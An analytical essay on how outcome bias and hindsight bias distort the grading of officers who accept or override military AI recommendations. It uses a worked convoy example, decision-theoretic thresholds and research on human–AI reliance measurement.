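# Outcome bias and hindsight bias in grading decisions to accept or override military AI advice

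## Accepting or overriding a machine's advice, and the two biases in judging it afterwards

When an officer follows or rejects a computer system's recommendation, someone else usually judges the choice later, knowing how it turned out. Psychologists have described two errors that this knowledge produces. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, although the result doesn't change what the decider could have known at the time. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning the result, that it was more foreseeable than it was. Both errors matter to armed forces that now give their officers a great deal of machine advice and want to know who uses it well.

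### What staffs receive, and who decides

The main American platform of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the research institute CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone imagery, analysts check the labels, and an algorithm ranks the weapons that could make the strike. Language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop alternative plans. A newer system, Agent Network, scans intelligence continuously and gives commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had over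 50,000 users and credited it with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran. An agreement of 1 October then opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

A human formally makes the decision in all these cases. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) quotes a Pentagon official who told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control. A person still answers for the approval, so that is the act a reviewer grades.

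A reliance decision is a person's choice to accept or override a machine's recommendation. Most such decisions are less dramatic than a strike. *The Machine Staff*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which software took under a minute to produce courses of action that scored 97 percent for viability. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. The vendor had cleaned the data and the trial lasted only two weeks, so the gap probably overstates the software's advantage. Experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of its plans unworkable, and each time they rejected a plan for that reason, they overrode the software.

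### How the two biases differ

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked twenty undergraduates to rate a physician's decision to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. The scale ran from −3, for a decision that was incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for one that was clearly correct. The same students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They rated it lower after the death even though they knew everything the physician knew, including the 8 percent risk, and so could learn nothing from the death about the quality of his thinking.

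*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic demonstration of hindsight bias, in which readers judged the probability of events rather than the quality of a decision. Fischhoff gave all readers the same short passage about the campaign that the British began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how probable each of four endings had been in light of it. Readers who did not know the ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Readers falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that ending 38.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent among readers who did not know the ending.

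Readers also weighed the evidence differently depending on who they believed had won. Those who believed in a British victory thought it important that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who believed in a Gurkha victory thought this rather irrelevant. In a later account, *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff names Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor as a strong influence on the research. Her study showed how people came to blame the Navy's commander, Kimmel, for missing signals that had been hidden in noise.

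Attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists two failures and one success. The success was for a companion experiment in which people tried to answer as though they did not know the ending. Each group in Fischhoff's Gurkha task also had only twenty readers. The experiment is therefore more useful for explaining hindsight bias than for estimating its size.

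Baron and Hershey described two ways a result can affect a reviewer's rating of a decision. In hindsight bias, the result changes how probable the reviewer thinks it was, which changes the rating. In outcome bias, the result changes the rating directly. They told students that the risk was 8 percent to try to rule out the first effect, and a bad result still lowered the rating. Reviewers of real decisions seldom have such a figure, so both biases may affect their ratings.

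### A convoy, a tool and a watch officer

Suppose a language-model tool recommends a route for a supply convoy. The watch officer, who runs the operations room for that shift, has a fresh report of suspicious activity near the road that is not in the tool's data. Given everything the officer knows, including this report, the tool has a 70 percent chance of being right that the route is safe. If the officer accepts bad advice, the convoy drives into an ambush, which counts as a loss of 100. If the officer overrides good advice, the convoy takes a longer road and arrives late, which counts as a loss of 20. Accepting good advice or overriding bad advice causes no loss. These numbers mean only that the ambush is five times as bad as the delay.

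The expected cost of a choice is the cost of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up:

- Accept: 0.30 × 100 = 30
- Override: 0.70 × 20 = 14

Overriding is therefore the sound decision, meaning the one with the lowest expected harm given what the decider knew or should have known at the time. The officer should overrule the tool even though it is probably right, because wrongly trusting it would do so much more harm than wrongly doubting it.

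On a quiet night, with no such report, let the tool's chance of being right be 95 percent. Accepting its advice has an expected loss of 5 and overriding it has one of 19, so accepting is sound. Suppose the officer accepts and the convoy is unlucky. A reviewer with outcome bias agrees that the danger was only 5 percent but marks the officer down anyway. A reviewer with hindsight bias finds hints in the log that now seem obvious and concludes that the danger must have been more like 30 percent. Overriding would have been right at 30 percent, so this reviewer's only mistake is the number. A written estimate from that night would correct the number, but it would not correct outcome bias, because the reviewer with that bias already accepts the 5 percent.

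### Eight cases, four grades

An officer can accept or override the advice, the choice can be sound or unsound, and the tool can turn out right or wrong, which makes eight cases. Four of them come from the quiet night, when accepting was the sound choice, and the other four from the night of the report, when overriding was.

| Choice | Night | Sound? | Tool turned out | Chance of this, given the choice | Cost | Grade from the result alone |
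|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Quiet | Yes | Right | 95% | 0 | Success |
| Accept | Quiet | Yes | Wrong | 5% | 100 | Error |
| Accept | Report | No | Right | 70% | 0 | Success (a lucky acceptance) |
| Accept | Report | No | Wrong | 30% | 100 | Error |
| Override | Report | Yes | Wrong | 30% | 0 | Success |
| Override | Report | Yes | Right | 70% | 20 | Error (a sound override) |
| Override | Quiet | No | Wrong | 5% | 0 | Success |
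| Override | Quiet | No | Right | 95% | 20 | Error |

A grader who looks only at results sees what the officer chose and whether the tool turned out right. Without the column for soundness, the eight cases merge into four. An officer who overrode the tool because of the report and delayed the convoy gets the same mark as one who overrode it for no reason on the quiet night. An officer who ignored the report, accepted the advice and was lucky that nothing happened gets the same mark as one who sensibly accepted it on the quiet night.

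The damage is worst on the night of the report, when a sound override turns out to be an error seven times in ten. Over a hundred such nights, an officer who always overrode would make 70 errors with a total harm of 1,400, while one who always accepted would make 30 errors with a total harm of 3,000. A grader who counted errors would promote the officer who always accepted, despite that officer doing more than twice the harm. Adding up the harm over all hundred nights would rank the two correctly, which is a point in favour of looking at results. On any single night, though, the officer who accepts has a 70 percent chance of having the better result.

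Researchers who study human–AI teams often grade decisions this way. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, named the practice outcome-graded reliance, which scores reliance by whether the machine turned out to be right in that case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, still defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. By that definition, the watch officer who acts on the report and delays the convoy has under-relied.

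The same method can also give identical decisions different grades. Fok and Weld imagine two identical loan applications on which an AI gives identical advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as right in one case and wrong in the other, although nobody could have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which scores a person by whether one could expect the machine to do better than the person in that case. For the convoy, "better" has to mean with less harmful consequences. If it meant only more accurate, the tool would be judged better because it is right seven times in ten, and this method too would count the sound override as a mistake.

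### Why military cases are harder

The convoy example has a known probability, but real cases rarely do. Fischhoff points out that nobody can refute a claim that a unique event had a 7 percent chance of happening, or a 98.6 percent chance. Repetition would help, but one officer may face only a handful of contested recommendations in a posting, no two of them alike. Thousands of decisions, like those on the 13,000 targets in Stanley's testimony, can show something about the system if anyone records how they ended, but they are spread over so many people and situations that they show much less about any one officer.

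An adversary can also feed a system decoy formations and spoofed signals without touching its software, as War on the Rocks notes, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* predicts attacks on the data behind such tools. A tool that was right 95 percent of the time last month may do far worse once an adversary learns to fool it. An officer who trusted it because of that record may have made a sound decision with a terrible result, or may have missed signs of deception that a careful officer would have caught, and the result alone does not show which.

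Graders often have no result to judge by. If the convoy takes the longer road, no one may ever learn whether the recommended one was safe. Baron and Hershey met the same difficulty in medicine, where the outcome of the treatment not chosen is usually unknown, and used gambles to study it. A near miss also gives graders no disaster to count. Homeland Security News Wire reports that US forces nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Other results become known only years later. In November 2026 Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, was still working out how early military AI had affected civilians in Somalia, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Even when the harm is known at once, as in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the machine's part in it can remain unclear for months.

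People who accept all of this still disagree about what a reviewer should do. Some would let results count in the grade, because commanders answer for what happens and outsiders seldom know what the officer knew. Others would grade the choice only on what the officer knew or should have known at the time. Still others would grade nobody and study the results closely to improve the tools and procedures.

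## The case for grading by results

Military regulations and naval custom provide the oldest support for counting results when grading an officer's decisions. Economists and philosophers have since added arguments that apply to any reviewer who can't see how someone reached a decision.

### Answering for the deed

The Department of the Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), in force since April, states that "Commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do." Commanders may delegate authority and hold subordinates responsible for their part, but they keep overall responsibility. The rule makes no exception for good intentions or bad advice. The Pentagon official quoted by Lyngaas applied the same rule to AI tools. A commander who could blame the software would have less reason to check whether it was reliable before putting it in the operations room.

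The Navy's best-known statement of the rule is "Hobson's Choice", an unsigned Wall Street Journal editorial about the loss of the destroyer-minesweeper USS Hobson. On 26 April 1952 the Hobson turned across the bow of the aircraft carrier USS Wasp in the North Atlantic. The carrier cut her in two, and 176 of the 237 people aboard the Hobson died. The editorial appeared less than three weeks later. Its main author was probably Vermont Royster, a journalist who had commanded a destroyer escort in the war. "This accountability is not for the intentions but for the deed," Royster wrote, in a passage reprinted in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 071* (2022). He admitted that this was cruel to well-meaning men, but he thought the alternative worse, because "men will not long trust leaders who feel themselves beyond accountability". In another passage, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's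 *The Salty Millennial* (2019), he complained that the rest of the country had accepted the plea "that what is done is beyond discussion".

Royster argues that people under command, such as soldiers in a convoy, cannot see whether the watch officer weighed the tool's advice or clicked through it. When the convoy is ambushed, they know only that someone sent them there. If the officer can always reply that the choice was sound at the time, and only a closed panel sees the reasoning, they may stop believing that reply.

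But answering for a result is different from being judged to have decided badly. In The Strategy Bridge's *A Tradition Older*, Michael Junge, a naval officer who teaches at the Naval War College, separates accountability, the duty to give an account of what one did, from culpability, or deserving blame. He complains that the Navy confuses the two when it calls its punishments "accountability actions". Royster's own experience supports Junge's distinction. During the war he ran a patrol boat aground on a causeway at Miami Beach, and an inquiry found him blameless because of a mechanical failure. In 1969 he defended the Navy's inquiry into North Korea's capture of USS Pueblo, in a column that The Strategy Bridge's *Accountability in the U.S. Navy* quotes at length. "The accounting can absolve as well as condemn," he wrote, and he credited that inquiry with showing the public that misjudgments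 higher up had sent an ill-prepared ship on an impossible mission.

On this reading, the tradition requires officers to explain a bad result but doesn't settle how they should be graded. The explanation and the grade are hard to separate in practice. Most captains of Wasp in that era became admirals, but Burnham McCaffree never did, even though the court of inquiry cleared him. Junge thinks the collision and the press coverage were the most likely reasons. The court also noted poor watch-keeping aboard Wasp, so those who passed him over may have had other reasons.

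The loss of Hobson is also a weak test of whether people's actions should count against them even when they reasoned well. Her captain, William Tierney, had commanded her for five weeks. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-071-1*, the officer of the deck objected that the left turn Tierney planned was dangerous, and proposed turning right and slowing down. Tierney overruled him and took control of the ship's movements. Even without knowing how the night ended, a reviewer could have faulted him for dismissing that warning.

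The court could not learn why Tierney turned when he did, because he died and the ship's logs sank with her. It offered three guesses: he had lost track of where the ships were, he had said "left" when he meant "right", or he had mistaken which side of the darkened carrier's bow he was on. It still concluded that he had committed a grave error of judgement. Without knowing his reasons, the court had to rely on the collision itself for much of the evidence.

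### What a result is worth when the reasoning is hidden

The economics paper *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses the same problem in employment, where an employer depends on a worker's effort but sees only the result. Luck also affects the result, so good work sometimes ends badly.

An employer who can watch the work can promise a fixed wage for the right amount of effort and a penalty for less, and the worker need not suffer for bad luck. An employer who cannot watch has no such option. Under a fixed wage the worker gains nothing from effort, which is tiring, so pay has to vary with the result. Holmstrom worked out how much it should vary. When the employer is indifferent to risk and the worker dislikes it, his rule is:

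1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · fₐ(x,a) / f(x,a)

Here x is the result, a is the worker's effort and s(x) is the pay for that result. U′ is the value to the worker of slightly more pay. It falls as pay rises, so the left side of the equation grows with pay. The constant λ sets the general level of pay. The probability of result x at effort a is f(x,a), and fₐ is the rate at which that probability changes as effort increases. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive. Pay is therefore above the general level for results that more effort makes more likely, and below it for results that more effort makes less likely. The difference grows with the strength of the connection between effort and result.

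Holmstrom then extended the rule to other kinds of information. Any sign of how hard the worker tried, however imperfect, can make both parties better off if it adds information that the result does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) describes it as reputedly the most robust result in the study of hidden effort. Holmstrom's proof checks only whether the worker would gain by trying slightly more or less, and the 2018 paper extends it to larger changes, such as not trying at all.

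The convoy from the previous section illustrates the principle. Suppose a report of suspicious activity reaches the operations room on one night in ten. A diligent officer reads it and overrides the tool, while a careless one accepts the tool's advice every night without checking for reports. On the earlier figures, the diligent officer's convoys are ambushed on 4.5 percent of nights (0.9 × 0.05) and the careless officer's on 7.5 percent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30). An ambush is more likely when the officer is careless, so it should count toward the grade, even though this will sometimes lower a diligent officer's grade.

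A needless delay should also count in the grade, but it should raise the mark. The careless officer never sends a convoy by the longer road, whereas the diligent one does so unnecessarily on 7 percent of nights (0.1 × 0.70). If carelessness always means accepting the advice, a needless delay is proof of diligence, and a reviewer who followed Holmstrom would reward it where one who counted errors would mark it down. If some officers override out of habit, delays would also count partly against them. Holmstrom's principle is therefore a poor defence of outcome-graded reliance, which treats every wrong call as a fault. To apply the principle, a reviewer needs some idea of how likely each result is under good and bad conduct.

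Grading by results also has a drawback in Holmstrom's model, because it makes the worker carry what Holmstrom calls "excess responsibility" for the outcome. His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine runs, on average, before it breaks. If the owner can see the effort, the best contract pays a fixed 1/4 for an effort of 1. If the owner sees only the running time, the payment starts at 1/16 if the machine breaks at once and rises the longer it runs. The repairman then makes half the effort, and Holmstrom's measure of the two parties' combined welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16. The owner still does better by using results than by ignoring them, but both would gain if the owner could see the effort.

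The principle applies even when results are only slightly informative, because the penalty can be smaller when the evidence is weaker. Armed forces can't adjust their penalties so easily. An officer either gets a promotion or doesn't, and either keeps a command or loses it, but a single ambush is only weak evidence about the person who accepted the advice. Unless results reveal enough to justify a penalty of that size, the risk to careful officers may outweigh the benefit of extra diligence. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, point out another gap. The principle shows that more precise information helps, but the size of the gain is hard to calculate and to compare with the cost of getting the information. A force that wanted to know whether the road it avoided had been safe might have to send a patrol to find out.

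An officer also differs from the repairman in already wanting the good result. Holmstrom's model assumes that effort burdens the worker and benefits the employer. In an operations room, the conflict between the officer's interests and the command's is narrower. At four in the morning, accepting the tool's advice is easier than checking it against the latest reports. Grades based on results can make checking worthwhile, but they can do much less for an officer who checked everything and weighed it badly.

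The case for using results weakens further when reviewers can see the officer's reasoning. Holmstrom himself says that an employer who can fully observe the work does not need to rely on results. A decision-support system can store the recommendation it displayed, the data behind it, the time the officer spent on it and any reason the officer typed. The Hobson court had no comparable record. Such a log is still incomplete. In the convoy example, the fresh report never entered the tool's data. The officer may have heard it over the radio, and a reviewer who read only the log would see an override with no apparent cause. Better records therefore make results less informative, but results can still add information in some cases.

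Holmstrom's penalties are also hard to treat as verdicts. In a footnote, he warns that it is not quite accurate to think of the employer as suspecting the worker of slacking after a poor result, because an employer who set the terms of pay already knows how hard a rational worker will try under them. The repairman whose machine breaks at once loses money even though the owner has no doubt that he did his job. He loses it because the prospect of the loss gave him a reason to work. An armed force could defend a penalty for a bad result in the same way, but it could not then also present the penalty as a finding that the officer had decided badly.

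### A bad result as evidence

Other defenders of grading by results claim that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. They include Hershey and Baron, the psychologists who demonstrated outcome bias. Their later paper, *Judgment by outcomes* (1992), examines when such judgement is justified. According to Lipshitz's summary of their criticism, in a 1995 paper also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, research on judging by outcomes had failed to establish that it was a bias.

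Baron and Hershey explained in 1988 how a result can legitimately matter. They distinguish what only the decider knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. When the decider knew things that the judge does not, the result is evidence about those things. They discuss an earlier study in which nurses rated a colleague who had left a bed railing down. Nurses who learned that the patient had fallen thought a fall more probable. This may have been hindsight bias, or it may have been a fair guess that the patient had been confused or sleeping badly, which the colleague could have seen. Baron and Hershey add that a judge who knows only the outcome can reasonably start by assuming that a disaster came from a bad decision.

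The case for relying on results is stronger when deciders have a motive to mislead the people judging them about what they knew. Heavier penalties for worse consequences can make sense because the severity of the harm is a clue to the degree of negligence, and because a simple rule of punishing by consequences may set a clearer precedent for others. Results can also teach a decider about the odds, though only over a series of similar decisions.

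An officer who has just lost a convoy in an ambush has a strong motive to remember receiving no warning. If nobody else knows whether one came in, a reviewer who ignored the ambush would have to take the officer's word for it.

Lipshitz objected that Hershey and Baron's argument rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "bad decisions lead to bad results" to "this bad result came from a bad decision". The inference is invalid as a deduction, but if bad decisions end badly more often than good ones do, a bad result does make a bad decision more probable, though perhaps only slightly. The objection is therefore a reason to use the inference cautiously. Baron and Hershey thought that judging by results was mostly harmless as a habit, but they too asked for more care where a severe punishment depends on the judgement, as in a malpractice suit.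 The same care is needed when a grade could damage an officer's career.

In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden went further and argued, for two independent reasons, that hindsight bias is often rational. By his definition, a reviewer shows hindsight bias when, after learning that an event occurred, they expect the decider's evidence for it to have been stronger than they expected before.

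One argument for grading by results is that the outcome can be a clue to evidence the reviewer lacks. Hedden imagines a juror who must decide how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of track. A long-serving railway employee would have seen things that no briefing could convey. Evidence generally points towards the truth more often than away from it, so the derailment makes it more likely that what the employee saw pointed to danger.

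In the convoy example, suppose that the officer always accepts the advice and the reviewer doesn't know whether a report came in that night. Before learning the result, the reviewer should estimate the danger, given the evidence available in the operations room, at 7.5 percent on average. After an ambush, the chance that there had been a report rises from 10 to 40 percent, because nights with a report account for 3 of the 7.5 percentage points. The reviewer's estimate of the danger should then double to 15 percent (0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30). An estimate of 30 percent would be justified only if the reviewer knew that there had been a report, and a reviewer who learned that there had been none should lower the estimate to 5 percent.

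Hedden's other reason applies even when the reviewer has all the evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence shows. He imagines someone who has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer but has half forgotten how to analyze it. One version of the formula gives exposed people a 99.9 percent chance of the cancer, the other gives 0.1 percent, and the person thinks each version equally likely to be correct. On learning that an exposed individual got the cancer, the person should become much more confident in the first version. Likewise, knowing the outcome may help a reviewer interpret ambiguous intelligence. Hedden concludes that efforts to hide outcomes from jurors may be misguided.

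Hedden's defence has limits, some of which he states. Reviewers can raise their estimates too far, or raise them to protect their self-esteem or feel closure. The defence also does not cover outcome bias, because Baron and Hershey's students already knew the risk of the operation and had no estimate to revise. All readers in Fischhoff's Gurkha experiment had the same passage, so the main possible justification for the shift in their estimates is uncertainty about how to interpret the passage. Hedden's argument shows that some shift could be reasonable, but not that a shift of 23 percentage points was.

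Hedden's assumption that evidence seldom misleads is also harder to defend in war. He allows that if a demon were systematically planting false evidence, learning that something had happened should make one less confident that the earlier evidence supported it. An enemy who uses decoys and spoofed signals is much like that demon. If the enemy had been working to make the road look safe, an ambush would be a reason to think the officer's screen had shown a safe road, and the reviewer should then be more lenient.

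A written estimate also limits the argument. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an essay on Hedden's side of the question, argues that people who are unsure exactly what they think, and who trust their own judgement, should raise their estimate of how strongly they had expected an event once it has happened. A commenter on the essay objected that the probability someone gave an event beforehand is fixed. That is true, but if nobody recorded the probability, people can be unsure what it was and can reasonably revise their guess. If the officer typed "5 percent" into the log that night, there is no guess to revise, though the reviewer can still ask whether 5 percent was a reasonable reading of the reports.

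### Paperwork and results

The most practical argument for grading by results is that reviewers who try to grade the decision process end up grading its documentation. Chinander and Schweitzer (2003) found in *The input bias* that irrelevant signs of effort, such as the time an employee spends in the office, sway people's judgements of quality. An officer who knows that reviewers will read the log can open every supporting document, wait a few minutes and type a paragraph of reasons, perhaps with a language model's help. None of this makes the road safer, whereas a bad result such as an ambush is much harder to disguise with paperwork.

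A related worry is that checklists can overlook poor judgement, as a case described by The Strategy Bridge illustrates. In 2013 a helicopter accident killed two pilots during flight operations from Commander Jana Vavasseur's ship. Neither the investigators nor five of the senior officers who reviewed their report faulted her. The last reviewer accepted that her manoeuvring had always stayed within the permitted limits, but he faulted her anyway, writing that he expected more of commanding officers than "the ability to stay within the written operating parameters". The Navy took her off the list for promotion to captain and cancelled her next command at sea. A reviewer who asked only whether she had followed the written limits would not have assessed the judgement that the last reviewer thought she lacked.

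The same case shows that results need interpretation too. Everyone who reviewed the accident knew that two men had died, but they drew opposite conclusions about her. Chinander and Schweitzer's finding also weakens the contrast between process and results, because the irrelevant effort swayed people who were judging the quality of outcomes. A thick file may therefore make a result look better, as well as a process. Someone also has to establish what the result was, and that person is often in the same chain of command.

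Reviewers also see a biased selection of results. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. If the helicopter and its crew had survived, Vavasseur would probably have kept her promotion after the same manoeuvres. An officer who ignores a warning, accepts the tool's advice and gets the convoy through is unlikely to be reviewed.

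## The case for grading what was known when the decision was made

An officer who ignores a warning and gets the convoy through has made the same bad decision as one who ignores it and loses the convoy. Reviewers who judge each decision only by what the officer knew, or should have known, can mark both down equally. The officer chooses the route, but the enemy and chance determine whether there is an ambush. If two officers have the same information and make the same choice, any difference between their grades must come from something neither of them controlled.

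Someone who wants results to count can accept much of this case. The arguments of Holmstrom and of Baron and Hershey for counting results are much weaker once a reviewer knows what the officer's screen showed, which reports had come in and how much time was available.

Carafano (2021), in *Memorial Day Questions*, draws a similar line for historians. He argues that they must keep to what a general knew when judging whether he made the best decision at the time, but may also use the consequences and anything that came to light later when working out how to decide better. His example is Operation Cobra, General Omar Bradley's carpet bombing of German lines in Normandy in July 1944, in which American bombs killed over 100 American soldiers and wounded 500. Bradley afterwards blamed the Army Air Forces for flying across the American lines instead of parallel to them. But the airmen had told him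 beforehand why a parallel approach was impractical, and had warned that bombing so close to his own troops would inevitably cause casualties among them.

Judging Bradley only on what he knew makes him look worse, because he can no longer claim that the airmen surprised him, but it doesn't settle whether he was wrong to go ahead. He knowingly risked his own soldiers' lives for a chance to break out of Normandy, and a reviewer would have to weigh the risk against the possible gain.

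### The override rule

The convoy example shows how to do that weighing. The arithmetic that gave 14 for overriding and 30 for accepting, when the tool had a 70 percent chance of being right, works for any probability. Let p be the chance that the tool is right, given everything the officer knows:

- Accept: (1 − p) × 100
- Override: p × 20

Overriding is sound when it has the lower expected cost:

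p × 20 < (1 − p) × 100

120p < 100

p < 100/120, or about 0.83

The officer should override whenever the tool's chance of being right is below about 83 percent. If A is the harm from wrongly accepting and D is the harm from wrongly overriding, the threshold is A / (A + D), so it depends only on the ratio of the two harms. When they are equal, the threshold is 50 percent and the officer should follow whichever judgement is more likely to be right. If an ambush were twenty times as bad as a delay, the threshold would be about 95 percent, and accepting and overriding would be almost equally good even on the quiet night.

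The probability p is also the chance that an override will look like a mistake afterwards. When p is just below the threshold, an override is sound but will look mistaken more than eight times in ten. A worse possible loss raises the threshold, so a careful officer will more often delay convoys on roads that were safe.

The formula also gives the size of a mistake. The expected loss from accepting is 100 − 120p higher than from overriding, a difference of 16 at a probability of 0.7 but only 4 at 0.8. An officer who accepts at 0.8 has made the wrong choice, but the added expected loss is a fifth of the loss from a delay. A reviewer who graded in proportion to that added loss would treat the choice as a small error, even if the convoy drove into an ambush.

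### Grading the strategy

Fok and Weld's strategy-graded reliance applies the same principle to teams of people and AI systems. They also object that under outcome-graded reliance, nobody can know whether trusting the advice was appropriate until the result is in. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to go badly. They then imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case where it errs, outcome grading counts that reliance as inappropriate.

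Another of their examples shows that outcome grading can miss differences in skill. Two people sort images with the help of an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. They follow it in those cases and otherwise answer for themselves. Unaided, one is right 80 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With the AI they reach 82 and 55 percent, yet both get near-perfect scores when their reliance is graded by outcome, because neither follows wrong advice. Similarly, two watch officers may both reject a dangerous route recommended by a tool, but one may choose a safe route and the other another dangerous one. A grader who checks only whether they were right to reject the tool's route will give them the same mark.

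Strategy grading depends on the information used to form the expectation, and Fok and Weld list several possibilities. An officer who knew only the tool's past record would treat every recommendation alike, and so could never do better than the better of officer and tool working alone. Knowing the details of the case helps, as when experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow. The recommendation itself can also help. If a tool is seldom wrong when it warns of danger but often wrong when it labels a road safe, the officer need only look closely at the roads labeled safe. Fok and Weld doubt that an AI's explanation adds much more, unless the person can use it to check the answer, as one can check a path drawn through a maze.

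Changing the information used to grade a decision can reverse the grade, as the fresh report did for the watch officer. Changing how harmful each kind of error is can also reverse it. Fok and Weld's advice to rely on whichever party is more likely to be correct is a special case of the override rule, in which both kinds of error are equally harmful.

### Measuring what a bad choice loses

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) takes costs into account. It describes a contradiction in earlier research. When people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed its advice more. But when researchers score the same experiments by outcome, most of the loss comes from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

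In their framework a person forms a judgement, sees the AI's recommendation and then chooses between the two. The reliance level is how often the person goes with the AI when the two differ. Guo and colleagues leave out the cases of agreement, because there the person would have given the same answer without the AI. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker who knows the probabilities and always picks the recommendation with the better expected payoff. The comparison uses four quantities:

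- R∅, the baseline, is the payoff from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, does better on average.
- R, the benchmark, is the payoff of the rational decision-maker who uses the information in each case.
- Rᵐ is the best payoff open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the payoff that the real person achieved.

The gap between R and R∅, written Δ, is the most that combining the two can add. Guo and colleagues then split the person's shortfall into two parts:

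Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that on 100 nights the tool recommends the short road and the watch officer is inclined to take the long one. On 50 of those nights there is a report of suspicious activity, and the other 50 are quiet. The figures are the same as earlier but expressed as costs instead of payoffs, so lower is better. Five officers would do as follows.

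| What the officer does | Nights accepted | Expected cost | Expected wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 100 | 1,750 | 17.5 |
| Always overrides | 0 | 1,650 | 82.5 |
| Accepts on quiet nights only | 50 | 950 | 37.5 |
| Accepts on all quiet nights and 25 report nights | 75 | 1,350 | 27.5 |
| Accepts on 40 quiet nights and 10 report nights | 50 | 1,250 | 42.5 |

The baseline is 1,650, the cost of always overriding, and the benchmark is 950, so using the reports well saves 700. The officer who accepts on 75 nights costs 400 more than the benchmark. There are only 50 quiet nights, so nobody who accepts that often could do better, and the whole excess is reliance loss (57 percent of the 700). The officer who accepts on 40 quiet nights and 10 report nights accepts as often as the rational decision-maker but picks some of the wrong nights, so the excess of 300 is all discrimination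 loss (43 percent). The first officer needs to trust the tool less, and the second needs to get better at telling the nights apart. A count of wrong calls would not show either problem, and it would rank the officer who always accepts first, even though that officer has the highest cost of the five.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Guo's team confirmed that people accepted the AI's answers more often than the rational decision-maker would, but found that this hurt their performance much less than accepting the wrong answers did. In Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the people that even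 a rational decision-maker would have gained little from using their judgments.

In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction from the start, though a slightly higher discrimination loss. This is some reason to have a watch officer write down a judgement before opening the tool's recommendation. A reviewer using the framework would need that judgement anyway.

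The method is itself vulnerable to hindsight. To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how probable each result was, but almost every case in these experiments was unique. For their main figures, Guo and colleagues treat the results that occurred as the true probabilities. They admit that this leaves no chance in the calculation, so the rational decision-maker effectively knows each answer in advance. The benchmark is then too high, and some of the measured loss is only bad luck. As a check, they grouped similar cases and estimated the probabilities for each group. This makes the benchmark too low, but their conclusions held. A reviewer with a dozen contested recommendations from one officer has too few cases to group, so the framework is better suited to evaluating a tool or a training course than to grading a single decision.

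It also allows only two choices, the person's or the AI's, whereas a watch officer could hold the convoy until morning.

### What experiments still count

Most researchers still grade reliance by outcome. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* sorted 22 experiments into three approaches. Ten compared people's final decisions with the correct answer. Ten also recorded what people thought before they saw the advice, and counted how often they switched to correct advice or stuck to a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed, an approach under which someone who drops a wrong answer for the AI's correct one shows "beneficial over-reliance". All three approaches depend on whether the AI turned out to be right.

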